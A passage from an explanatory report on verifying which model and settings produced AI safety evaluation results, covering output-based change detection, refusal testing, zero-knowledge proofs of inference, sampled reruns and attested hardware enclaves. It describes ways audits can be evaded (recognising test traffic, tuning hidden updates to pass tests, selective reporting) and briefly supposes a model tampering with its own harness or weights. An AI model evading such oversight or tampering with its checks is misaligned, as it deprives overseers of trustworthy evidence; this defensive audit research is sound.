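| Temperature raised to 1.5 or 2.0 | 30% |
| Temperature set to zero | 60% |
| Different reasoning effort | 61% |
| Different base model | 78% |

Zhang and colleagues count the low figure for a slight temperature change as a success because such a change doesn't save a reseller money. A safety auditor might disagree, since a small change in settings could still affect refusals. The different base models came from a pool of only three, so the 78% may not hold for others.

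Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested more recent models. A *relay* is a service that passes customers' requests to models run by others. The researchers prompt the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, and record how often it picks each option. They compare these frequencies with a trusted sample on each prompt, then combine the evidence so that a strong difference on a single prompt can be enough to flag a mismatch.

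The study covered 16 models from ten families, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, giving 240 possible substitutions of one model for another. Each audit collected 50 answers to each of five prompts and compared them with a stored sample of 1,000 answers per prompt. For the four claimed models the researchers examined most closely, the audits reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time at a nominal 5% false-alarm rate. This average gives little weight to false alarms, because only one of the 16 comparisons for each claimed model used answers from that model. A 5% false-alarm rate would lower the average by only 0.3 percentage points.

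An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the reference sample cost between 6 and 96 cents. At these prices, an outsider could check many relays every day.

The researchers also tested 26 changes to settings that left the model unchanged. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% after moderate ones, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. A failed audit therefore doesn't establish that a relay substituted another model, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't determine the cause of a failure.

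### Noticing a small change

Chauvin and colleagues aimed to detect any change behind an endpoint, however small. Their method, B3IT, looks for *border inputs*, which are prompts where the model is almost equally likely to begin its response with either of two words.

A model gives each possible next token a score, and the temperature controls how strongly it favours the highest one. When the choice is between two tokens whose scores differ by *d*, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring one at temperature *T* is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/*T*)). If the scores tie, the probability is 50% at any temperature above zero. If an update then moves the scores apart by 0.05, the probability rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.3% at 0.01. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can therefore make a model that chose two tokens equally often choose one of them nearly every time.

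To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short random prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose answers don't all start with the same word. The auditor then samples five of these prompts 50 times each to build a reference. Later checks sample each prompt only three times. An unchanged model that chooses evenly between two words would give the same word all three times on a quarter of prompts, but on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time. B3IT measures how much the word frequencies have changed on each prompt and averages the results.

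Chauvin and colleagues made small changes to nine open-weight models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the chance that a method would rate a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. B3IT scored 0.9, and 0.87 when the change was a single training step. The best other method that used only text scored 0.61 at the same cost of about $2.20 a year for hourly checks.

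The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these: the company had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a different model. Nobody has confirmed what happened at most of the others, so the live study can't establish B3IT's false-alarm rate. The method also doesn't work on every endpoint, because it needs border inputs, and a separate search of 131 inexpensive endpoints found them on 78%.

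### Which method answers the safety question

These methods solve different problems, and a good result on one doesn't carry over to another.

| Question | Example | What it leaves open for Model X |
|---|---|---|
| Which known model is this? | LLMmap | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Does this endpoint match a trusted one? | Model Equality Testing; the relay audit | Which part changed, and whether it matters |
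| What share of answers comes from another model? | IRIS | Whether the main model has changed slightly |
| Has anything changed since the last check? | B3IT | Whether the change affects safety |
| Does it still refuse harmful requests? | Comparing refusal rates | Changes in other behaviour |

The main experiments behind the first four rows show that outsiders can often detect a different model or a small change in the weights. The experiments didn't measure refusals, so they don't show how often outsiders would catch a change that made a model less safe.

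Model X's developer loosened the model's filter in April without changing its weights. The filter never blocks requests for random digits or colours, so IRIS, the relay audit and B3IT could all miss the change, even if Model X now answers harmful questions that it used to refuse. To detect it, the auditor would have to send requests that the filter might block.

An auditor could need fewer requests by choosing ones near the boundary between refusal and compliance. If the tested version refuses these requests half the time and the public version refuses them 65% of the time, sending about 167 requests to each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor should still test clearly dangerous requests separately, because a model can become stricter on borderline requests without becoming safer on clearly dangerous ones.

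The auditor could run a cheap change detector every day and repeat the refusal test after an alarm. They should also repeat the test on a fixed schedule, since the detector could miss a new filter.

### References, noise and recognisable tests

All these comparisons need a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, the auditor can download the weights and generate one. For a closed model, the auditor has to collect it from the developer's endpoint, ideally during the original evaluation. An auditor who starts after launch can use the public endpoint's earlier answers as the reference, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This can reveal later changes but not whether the launched model was the one evaluated.

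Ordinary differences in how companies run a model can make an unchanged model look changed. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts of two open-weight models and to their own copies, all set to choose the most likely token each time. The answers never matched exactly. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open-weight model. Even a single provider's answers can vary with the number of requests its servers process together.

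Before looking for a change, an auditor can measure an endpoint's normal day-to-day variation by sampling it on several days. A difference that regularly appears between two ordinary days isn't good evidence of an update. But an auditor who sets the threshold high enough to ignore all such variation may also miss small changes that matter.

A provider can defeat any of these methods by recognising the test requests and handling them differently from other traffic. The results would then apply only to the service the auditor received. Ristea and Mavroudis add that even an unlimited number of requests may not expose a concealed update if the provider has tuned it to pass the expected tests. Statistical tests are therefore better at catching careless or undisclosed changes than determined deception.

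### What a pass and a fail warrant

A pass means the auditor found no difference large enough to reject the null hypothesis, not that the models are identical. The result applies only to the kind of request tested, at the time of the test and through the account used. A useful report would read, "We found no difference in refusal rates, and our test had an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 98% to 95%."

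A failed test is evidence that the answers come from different distributions, but when real changes are rare, many failed tests can be false alarms. Suppose the refusal rate has fallen from 98% to 95% in one check out of ten, and nothing has changed in the other nine. If the test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a failure means there is a 64% chance that the refusal rate has fallen. If an independent second test also fails, the chance rises to about 97%.

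Two fails justify asking the developer what changed and repeating the safety test before anyone applies the old score to the public version. They don't establish that the developer swapped the model or lied about it, because a new system prompt, a filter or a different temperature could also cause them. The public version might even be safer. Confirming the developer's answer independently requires evidence from the computation itself, through a proof of inference or attested hardware.

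## Proving a run with cryptography or by repeating part of it

Sending requests to Model X can reveal signs that the model has changed, but it can't establish which weights produced an answer. The developer can provide that evidence by attaching a mathematical proof to its results or by letting someone with access to the weights rerun part of the test. Either way, the developer should first publish a cryptographic commitment, so that it can't swap the model or edit the records afterwards.

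### Commitments

A *commitment* is a short value that fixes a file without revealing it. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues write it as *com* = Commit(*m*; *ρ*), where *m* is the file and *ρ* is a random string that the developer keeps secret. To *open* the commitment, the developer reveals *m* and *ρ*, and anyone can then recompute the value and check that it matches *com*. A commitment is *hiding* if it reveals nothing about the file, and *binding* if nobody can feasibly find a different file that opens it.

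The random string matters when a file is easy to guess. If Model X's developer published the plain hash of a file containing only the number of refusals, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 500 and look for the match. Mixing in a long random string prevents this.

If the developer commits to Model X's weights on 1 March, it can't later claim that it tested different weights under that commitment. But it could still commit to one set of weights and run another, so it also has to show that the committed weights produced the answers.

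### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a *prover* convince a *verifier* that a statement is true without revealing the secret data that make it true. For Model X, the statement could be, "I know weights that match this commitment, and on these 500 requests they produce 490 refusals under this scoring rule." The commitment, requests and scoring rule are public, but the weights stay secret.

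Such a proof needs three properties:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- *Soundness*: if the weights produced only 480 refusals, the developer has a negligible chance of getting a proof of 490 accepted.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

A verifier can check a huge computation without redoing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a random test can check a product with far less work than computing it. Let *A* and *B* be tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The ordinary way to compute *AB* takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer *C*, the verifier can pick a random list *r* of 1,000 numbers and test whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which takes only three million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the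 two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use more elaborate random checks of this kind and add cryptography to hide the weights.

### From one answer to a score

Peng and colleagues distinguish *verifiable inference*, which proves one output, from *verifiable testing*, which proves a score on a declared test set. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, combined the two in what they describe as the first end-to-end demonstration for arbitrary models. A *zkSNARK* is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. Applied to Model X, their procedure works like this:

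1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and converts the model into a fixed set of equations. This produces a large *proving key* for the developer and a small *verification key* for everyone else.
2. The developer or an auditor chooses the 500 requests.
3. The developer runs the model normally, then proves that weights with the published hash produce each recorded answer.
4. It combines the 500 proofs into evidence for the total.
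5. Later, a user can challenge an answer, and the developer has to prove that weights with the same hash can produce it.

In the fourth step, the developer can either publish all the proofs with the answers, so that anyone can recompute the score or look for other problems, or add a further proof that reveals only the score. Publishing the answers would usually be better for ordinary refusals, but the developer would have good reason to hide them for tests about nerve agents.

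Generating a proof takes much longer than generating an answer, so South and colleagues suggest a "predict, then prove" approach, in which the user gets the answer immediately and the proof later. They acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee slightly. The proof shows that the developer has weights that can produce the answer, but not that its servers used those weights to produce it. This matters for refusals, because two versions of Model X may give the same stock apology. The developer could then prove that the tested version produces the apology even if the other version had sent it. Users would learn more by asking for proofs of long, distinctive answers.

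### The first working system

South and colleagues tried their system on eight kinds of model, from simple statistical classifiers to a small language model.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 KB | 715 KB |
| Support vector machine | 30 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 23 KB | 16 MB |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 26 KB | 276 MB |
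| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older network for sequences) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
| nanoGPT (a language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |

Proving time depends on how many operations a model performs, not just on how many parameters it has. The image generator has four times as many parameters as nanoGPT but took a twentieth of the time to prove. Memory was the main obstacle, because the machine has to hold the whole proving key.

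This system also requires a separate proof for each token a language model generates. If Model X were as small as nanoGPT and its 500 answers averaged 100 tokens, the developer would need 50,000 proofs, which would take one machine about 4.4 years. Many machines could share the work, but South and colleagues accepted that their system was too slow for the most capable models.

### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

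Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model from the LMArena case, appears to be the largest language model with a reported proving speed. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) demonstrated its method on the larger DeepSeek-V3, so which model holds the size record depends partly on what counts as a demonstration. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, which proves answers from an integer version of Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre chip.

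Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes another system from the same month. Sable handles smaller models but longer texts.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B: about 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text reported | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time per token | About 9 milliseconds | About 23 milliseconds for a 4,096-token text |
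| Compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 s on 24 processor threads | 19 s on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The "times" figures for the two systems use different baselines, so they can't be compared directly. Sable costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request at public GPU prices, or about $16 per million tokens. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, FlashProve would cost about $7.60 per million tokens, based on its speed.

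If Model X were the size of Maverick and each request and answer fitted into 1,024 tokens, proving all 500 would take about 78 minutes on one H100, or $4 at the assumed price, after a 39-minute set-up for the model. The proofs would fill about 9 GB, and checking them one by one would take a little over two hours. By default, FlashProve checks only one token of each text. It can also check every token of an answer, but to a looser standard. Ticong says in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token causes no measurable loss of speed.

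The computation required is therefore no longer a strong objection to proving a short refusal test on a model like Maverick. Tests of agents are much harder to prove. If 100 tasks used a million tokens each, FlashProve would need over ten days on one H100 at its present speed, and there are no reported proofs from either system for texts nearly that long.

Another limitation of Sable is that its proofs reveal some information about the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

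FlashProve is also a long way from routine use. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match, and the code's public page describes it as an unmaintained research artifact. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to adopt it. The reported speeds of both systems come from their developers, but other people can run the published code. As of 12 August, outsiders couldn't rerun the benchmarks for a product called Attestable, and its makers hadn't named the proof system they used, according to noze's review of its launch, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

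### The proved model is a near-copy

Proof systems work with whole numbers, whereas companies normally run language models in *floating-point arithmetic*, which rounds after each step. The order of the steps can therefore change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. On a real server, the order can depend on the software and on how many requests the chip is processing together. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be different.

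FlashProve and Sable avoid this by replacing the model with an integer version that always gives the same result. The integer version doesn't exactly match the original model. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's agreed with its original at 90.6% to 93.2%. These differences add up over a whole answer. Ticong reports that none of 192 answers from ordinary floating-point runs matched FlashProve's integer model at every token.

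Sable's integer versions of two newer Qwen models still scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but those tests don't measure refusals. If Model X's developer gave every customer the integer version, the proof would cover the model that people use. Otherwise, the proof would cover a closely related model, much like a quantized copy, and the developer should run the 500 requests on both versions and report any difference.

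*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is designed to avoid the replacement. The developer runs its normal floating-point model, commits to a record of the computation, and then proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within a rounding tolerance. If a share *σ* of the computation is wrong, *k* independent checks find at least one wrong piece with probability 1 − (1 − *σ*)^*k*. But the default guarantee begins only at *σ* = 0.5, so a developer could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. A stricter threshold needs more checks and therefore more computation. Proving one reply from a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 103 times as long as generating it. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the proof that the system's faster version fully hides the secret data is unfinished.

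Sampling also reduces the computation needed to prove runs of larger models. Song's *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proving five of the 163 blocks in a run of Llama-2-70B in 1,259 seconds, with three of the five chosen at random. Three random blocks would include an altered one about 88% of the time if someone had altered half the blocks, but only about 2% of the time if they had altered just one.

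*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that reveals only a sampled path through the network. Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took about 6 milliseconds, and producing a proof took far less. An older system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof, but that proof covers every step of the run.

### Rerunning a random sample

Rerunning part of an evaluation doesn't require this mathematics, but the developer has to trust the checker with the weights. The developer saves each request, answer and random seed, and publishes a commitment to the complete log. The checker picks item numbers at random, the developer reveals those records, and the checker reruns them on the committed weights.

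The checker can feed each request and its recorded answer through the model in one pass, without generating new answers, to see whether the weights and seed would have produced those tokens. This also makes a log hard to fabricate, because the developer would need answers consistent with the weights, and the practical way to get them is to run the test.

If the developer altered a share *f* of the items, *n* random reruns include at least one altered item with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *f* = 5%, 59 reruns give a 95% chance of including one. A test of 500 items requires slightly fewer, because the checker never draws the same item twice.

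| Answers altered out of 500 | Change in Model X's score | Reruns for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | From 93% to 98% | 56 |
| 10 | From 96% to 98% | 129 |
| 5 | From 97% to 98% | 225 |
| 1 | From 97.8% to 98% | 475 |

Reruns can therefore catch large alterations with little work. They are less efficient when a few items decide the outcome, as in the test of 100 dangerous tasks where 15 successes would trigger extra safeguards. Suppose the model succeeded on 15 tasks, but the developer marked three of those as failures and reported 12 successes. The false entries must be among the 88 reported failures, so the checker should sample only those, but would still have to rerun 55 of them for a 95% chance of finding a false one.

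The developer has to publish the commitment before anyone draws the sample, or it could correct the chosen records and leave the others false. It also shouldn't control the draw, because a sample of 56 misses all 25 altered answers about once in 20 draws, and a developer who could redraw in secret would soon get such a sample. Song reports that a prover using *Seal, Then Sample* could search for a favourable draw in 12.5 milliseconds unless the random numbers came from outside.

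Customers can't do these reruns because they don't have the weights and often can't see the full prompt, but an auditor working at the developer's offices could. Rerunning 56 of 500 items takes roughly 11% of the computation of the original test, whereas a full proof takes dozens of times as much computation as the test. When both sides accept the same auditor, reruns are usually the better choice. Proofs are more useful when the developer won't show anyone its weights, or when the public doesn't trust the auditor.

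### When honest reruns disagree

In *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services*, Canim, Kundu and Payne (2019) made an early proposal to run a model twice with the same random seed and treat any mismatch as fraud. They assumed that the seed made the runs identical, but with today's language models, rounding alone can produce a mismatch, so anyone applying this rule would accuse honest developers.

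Newer methods allow for small differences. Song summarises several of them:

- TOPLOC stores a compact summary of some of the model's internal values, and the checker accepts values that are close enough. It needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 MB per million tokens.
- DiFR compares runs that use the same seed, or compares compressed internal values. It distinguished 4-bit quantized copies from the original almost perfectly.
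- Verde makes the arithmetic exactly reproducible, which removes the problem but slows one type of computation on a single GPU by 58% to 98%. It also needs at least one honest party among those repeating the run.

Even if a checker accepts small differences, rounding may make some honest items fail the comparison. If 1% did, rerunning 59 items from an honest log would produce at least one failure 45% of the time. One failure should lead to a closer look, perhaps a repeat on the original type of hardware, and not to an accusation. But a generous tolerance lets small deliberate changes through, so the checker should test the tolerance beforehand on honest runs and on copies with known alterations.

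### A valid proof of a misleading score

Even a perfect proof can certify a score that is of little use to users. Luck and colleagues produced models that scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. The cryptography worked correctly, because the models did get those scores on the audit data. The gap was possible because the developer knew the audit data before having to commit to a model.

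The results for fairness were similar. Some models treated two groups almost identically in the audit but almost completely differently on other data. Common statistical tests, which compare the training data with the audit data, often detected nothing suspicious.

Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. Several were vulnerable because their papers either didn't say when the developer sees the audit data or suggested using public datasets. Luck and colleagues stress that the schemes certify less than a reader might assume, but aren't technically broken. South and colleagues had already acknowledged that, in their own system, a developer could tailor a model to the benchmark and still pass every check.

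Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how large the gap could be for Model X. But developers of language models also have access to public test questions, so relying on a proof about a public test would be unwise.

### Commit first, then draw the test

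The remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh test items. The developer then runs the model on those items and proves the score. It can't adapt the weights to the items after seeing them, because the changed weights would no longer match the commitment.

Luck and colleagues prove that this works for any property an auditor can estimate from a sample. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most *t* and accepts the model if its measured error rate is at most *t* + *δ*. With *n* independent items, a model whose true error rate exceeds *t* + 2*δ* passes with probability at most 2*e*^(−2*nδ*²). With 10,000 items and *δ* = 2 percentage points, that probability is below 0.1%.

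This formula covers every possible error rate, so it requires more items than are necessary for Model X. If the committed version refused 490 of 500 fresh requests, ordinary statistics would give 95% confidence that its true refusal rate was above about 96.6%. This calculation would be invalid if the developer had tuned Model X to those 500 requests.

The auditor can still publish a plan beforehand, including the number of items, the subjects and the scoring rule, as long as the items themselves stay secret. The main difficulty is finding new items. Once the developer has seen the 500 requests, the auditor can't safely reuse them for the next version, and specialists may need weeks to write good questions about dangerous biology. One solution is to write a large private pool of items and draw a small part of it for each audit. Publishing a hash of the pool in advance would stop the auditor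 from changing it to favour or harm a particular developer.

The fresh requests also have to come from the right source. If the auditor draws 500 new but blunt requests, the proof supports a claim only about blunt requests.

### Outside the proved computation

Most proofs of this kind cover only the weights and the calculation that turns an input into an output. When Model X's developer loosened the model's filter in April, the weights stayed the same, so proofs tied to the March commitment would still pass. To cover the filter, the developer would have to commit to it as well and prove that each answer went through it. Song's design does this for hidden system prompts, but not for separate classifiers that screen the answers.

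When a model uses a tool such as a search engine, the developer can prove that the model produced its answer after receiving a certain result, but not that the tool returned that result. Grading can also fall outside the proof. A proof can easily include a rule that compares multiple-choice answers, but South and colleagues note that proving a coding score privately would also require proving that the generated program ran correctly. If a person or another company's model does the grading, the verifier has to trust the grader or check the marks separately.

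A proof of one run doesn't rule out selective reporting either, because the developer could run the test several times and prove only the best run. Sable can prevent this for a single answer by deriving the model's random word choices from a number the client supplies. An auditor could do the same for the whole test by supplying one number after the developer commits to the model, so the developer would have only one valid run to prove.

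## Running evaluations inside attested hardware

A developer can also run a test on a processor that signs a statement about the software it is running. This takes far less computation than a mathematical proof, and the developer doesn't have to show its weights to a checker. But everyone who relies on the result has to trust the company that made the processor.

Normally, whoever controls a server can read anything in its memory and change any program on it. A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that prevents this. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The server's operator can still switch the enclave off, but can't read the test questions inside it or alter the answers. An *attestation* is a signed statement about the enclave's software.

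### How a machine attests to its software

Suppose Model X's developer rents a server with an enclave, and an auditor elsewhere wants to know what the server is running. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues describe roughly this procedure:

1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into the chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
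2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing control to it. The list of hashes is the *measurement*.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
4. The auditor sends a *nonce*, a random number that nobody has used before.
5. The chip signs the measurement, the enclave's new public key and the nonce.
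6. The auditor checks the signature against the maker's certificate, the measurement against the expected values, and the nonce against the one it sent.
7. If everything matches, the auditor encrypts the test questions with the enclave's public key and sends them.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) write the core of the attestation as *σ* = Sign(*sk*; Hash(*code*), *nonce*), where *sk* is the chip's secret key.

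The signature check prevents the operator from forging the report. The measurement check detects a genuine chip running the wrong program. The nonce prevents the operator from resending an old report from before it changed the software. Including the enclave's new public key in the report prevents the operator from showing the auditor a genuine report and then collecting the questions on a different machine.

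The weights usually arrive after start-up, so the first measurement doesn't cover them. The measured program has to hash the weights when they arrive and have the chip sign that hash as well.

### Why the build has to be reproducible

A measurement is a long number that lets the auditor confirm that the server is running some fixed program. From the number alone, the auditor can't tell whether that program sends 500 requests to Model X or just prints "98%". To find out, the auditor has to connect the number to source code that somebody can read.

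Compiling turns source code into the file that a machine runs. Two people who compile the same code often get slightly different files, and therefore different hashes, for example because each file contains the time it was compiled. A *reproducible build* removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the published code gets the same file and the same measurement. The auditor can compile the code or rely on someone else who has. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

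Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because their source code is secret. Trask and colleagues accept this because the auditor already trusts the chip maker's signature. These layers are also identical for every customer, so an operator can't alter them to deceive one auditor.

Anything that affects the result but loads outside the measurement is a weakness. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes this problem in the enclaves that run WhatsApp's private AI features. The system loaded some configuration files after taking its measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those files to run harmful code without changing the measurement. Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high severity, and also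 discusses fixes. If Model X's system prompt were in such a file, the developer could rewrite the prompt without changing the attestation.

A measurement also describes the software only at the moment it loaded. Trask and colleagues note that if an enclave allows remote login, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed the report. The measured software therefore has to exclude remote login and restrict outgoing messages. If it blocks all other connections, the attestation also supports the claim that the model had no internet access. That claim was false in some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

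Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt immediately if a model tampered with its own harness or weights, because the hash would no longer match. That doesn't follow from the procedure they describe. It would need an additional program that keeps measuring the software during the run, and the model might tamper with that program too.

### The three steps of an attestable audit

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a full procedure for safety tests and built a prototype. It has three steps.

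In the optional *preparation* step, the developer sends its encrypted weights to an enclave, which makes a quantized copy, hashes the original and the copy, and publishes an attestation linking the two hashes. The developer then receives the encrypted copy.

In the *audit*, the developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation before uploading anything to the enclave. The developer uploads the encrypted model weights, and the auditor uploads the test questions and the code that runs and scores the test, also encrypted. The enclave runs the test in a *sandbox*, a closed-off space from which neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the enclave. It releases one overall result and publishes in a public log an attestation that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test.

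In *attested use*, another enclave downloads those attestations and loads the developer's weights. It shuts down if the weights' hash doesn't match the audited one. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with its own attestation, which links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer. If Model X gave someone a bomb recipe, that person could show a regulator that the audited model had written it.

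According to the text describing the audit, the attestation covers the result, but in the pseudocode the chip signs only the hashes of the model and the test. This is probably a slip, but a real system has to include the result in the signed data, or somebody could attach a different score to a genuine attestation.

For Model X, an attested audit could confirm most of the reported run:

| Part of the claim | What the attestation can establish |
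|---|---|
| Weights | The hash of the weights that took the test |
| Requests | The hash of the test set |
| Settings and harness | The hash of the code, if it includes the settings |
| Scoring | The rule applied, if the grader ran inside the enclave |
| Other runs | Nothing, unless a log records every run |
| Public system | Nothing, unless the public system is attested as well |

Selective reporting remains possible because the operator can always switch the enclave off. A developer that disliked a result could stop the enclave from publishing the attestation and run the evaluation again. In the design of Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave also publishes an attestation when it starts, so a log of these would reveal runs that never produced a result. But the startup attestation doesn't identify the model, so an auditor would still have to ask what the unfinished runs were.

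Releasing only one overall result keeps the questions and weights secret, but then no one can read the answers or score them under a different rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The enclave could instead encrypt the full transcripts for the auditor and include their hash in the attestation.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record of this kind for public agencies that use language models to help assess grant applications. The record contains hashes of the applicant's original file and of the cleaned-up text that the model received, a measurement of the model and scoring guide, and the model's output. An applicant who suspected that the agency had cut part of the proposal could ask an auditor to compare the two versions. Bicakci adds that attestation can't certify that the model made a good decision.

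### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. This kind of enclave can't use a *GPU*, the type of chip that normally runs language models, so the model ran on an ordinary processor. For comparison, they also ran the model on the same kind of processor without an enclave and on a GPU, using 500 prompts for each test.

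| | Enclave | Processor without an enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.89 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

These prices make the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The paper's overhead figure of 21.7 times matches the ratio for the processor without an enclave (2.61 / 0.12), so it appears to leave out the enclave's cost.

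Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU. The enclave slowed the processor by only about 10%, but it doubled the hourly price because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to give the enclave the same number of processor cores.

If Model X were this small and its 500 answers averaged 100 tokens, generating them in the enclave would cost about $2.90 and take seven and a half hours, which is acceptable for a test that determines whether the model is released. A set of 100 agent tasks at a million tokens each would be impractical, because it would cost $5,800 and take one machine 1.7 years.

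Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Trask and colleagues, who later used a GPU enclave, cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% extra computation. They don't report their own measurement, so the overhead for a full evaluation on a large model is still uncertain, but computation no longer looks like the main obstacle.

### The assumption behind a quantized copy

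The prototype's enclave had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a copy with 4-bit weights. If the developer gives customers that copy, the audit covers the model they use. But the design lets the developer deploy the full model and rely on the audit of the copy, which the paper calls "a valid approximation".

The attestation from the preparation step proves that a stated procedure turned the full model into the copy, but not that the two behave alike, so somebody still has to test both.

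The comparisons by Schnabl and colleagues are too small to confirm their suggestion that even heavy quantization may have little effect on toxicity. On 500 prompts, the 2-bit copy gave 10 toxic replies, the 4-bit copy 12 and the 8-bit copy 11. If the samples are independent, the margin of error for the difference between two such rates is about 1.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the rates themselves.

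On MMLU, the quantized copy in the enclave scored 51.4%, 7.5 points lower than the full-precision model on the GPU. Part of the gap came from replies that the harness couldn't interpret, and without them the copy's accuracy was 57.4%. The two set-ups also allowed different amounts of text, so quantization may not explain the rest of the gap. Whatever the cause, a customer of the full-precision model couldn't treat the copy's score as that model's score.

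### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Two pilots have tried GPU enclaves with organisations that wanted to keep secrets from each other. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the privacy software PySyft, ran the first in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes that pilot.

The test used GPT-2, a small public model that stood in for Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud. Each side could inspect a mock version of the other's material, so a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real material. Both sides then reviewed and signed the code.

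The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that, and the steps done by people took much longer. The pilot used five rows, which is far too few to measure a model, but it was meant to test the procedure.

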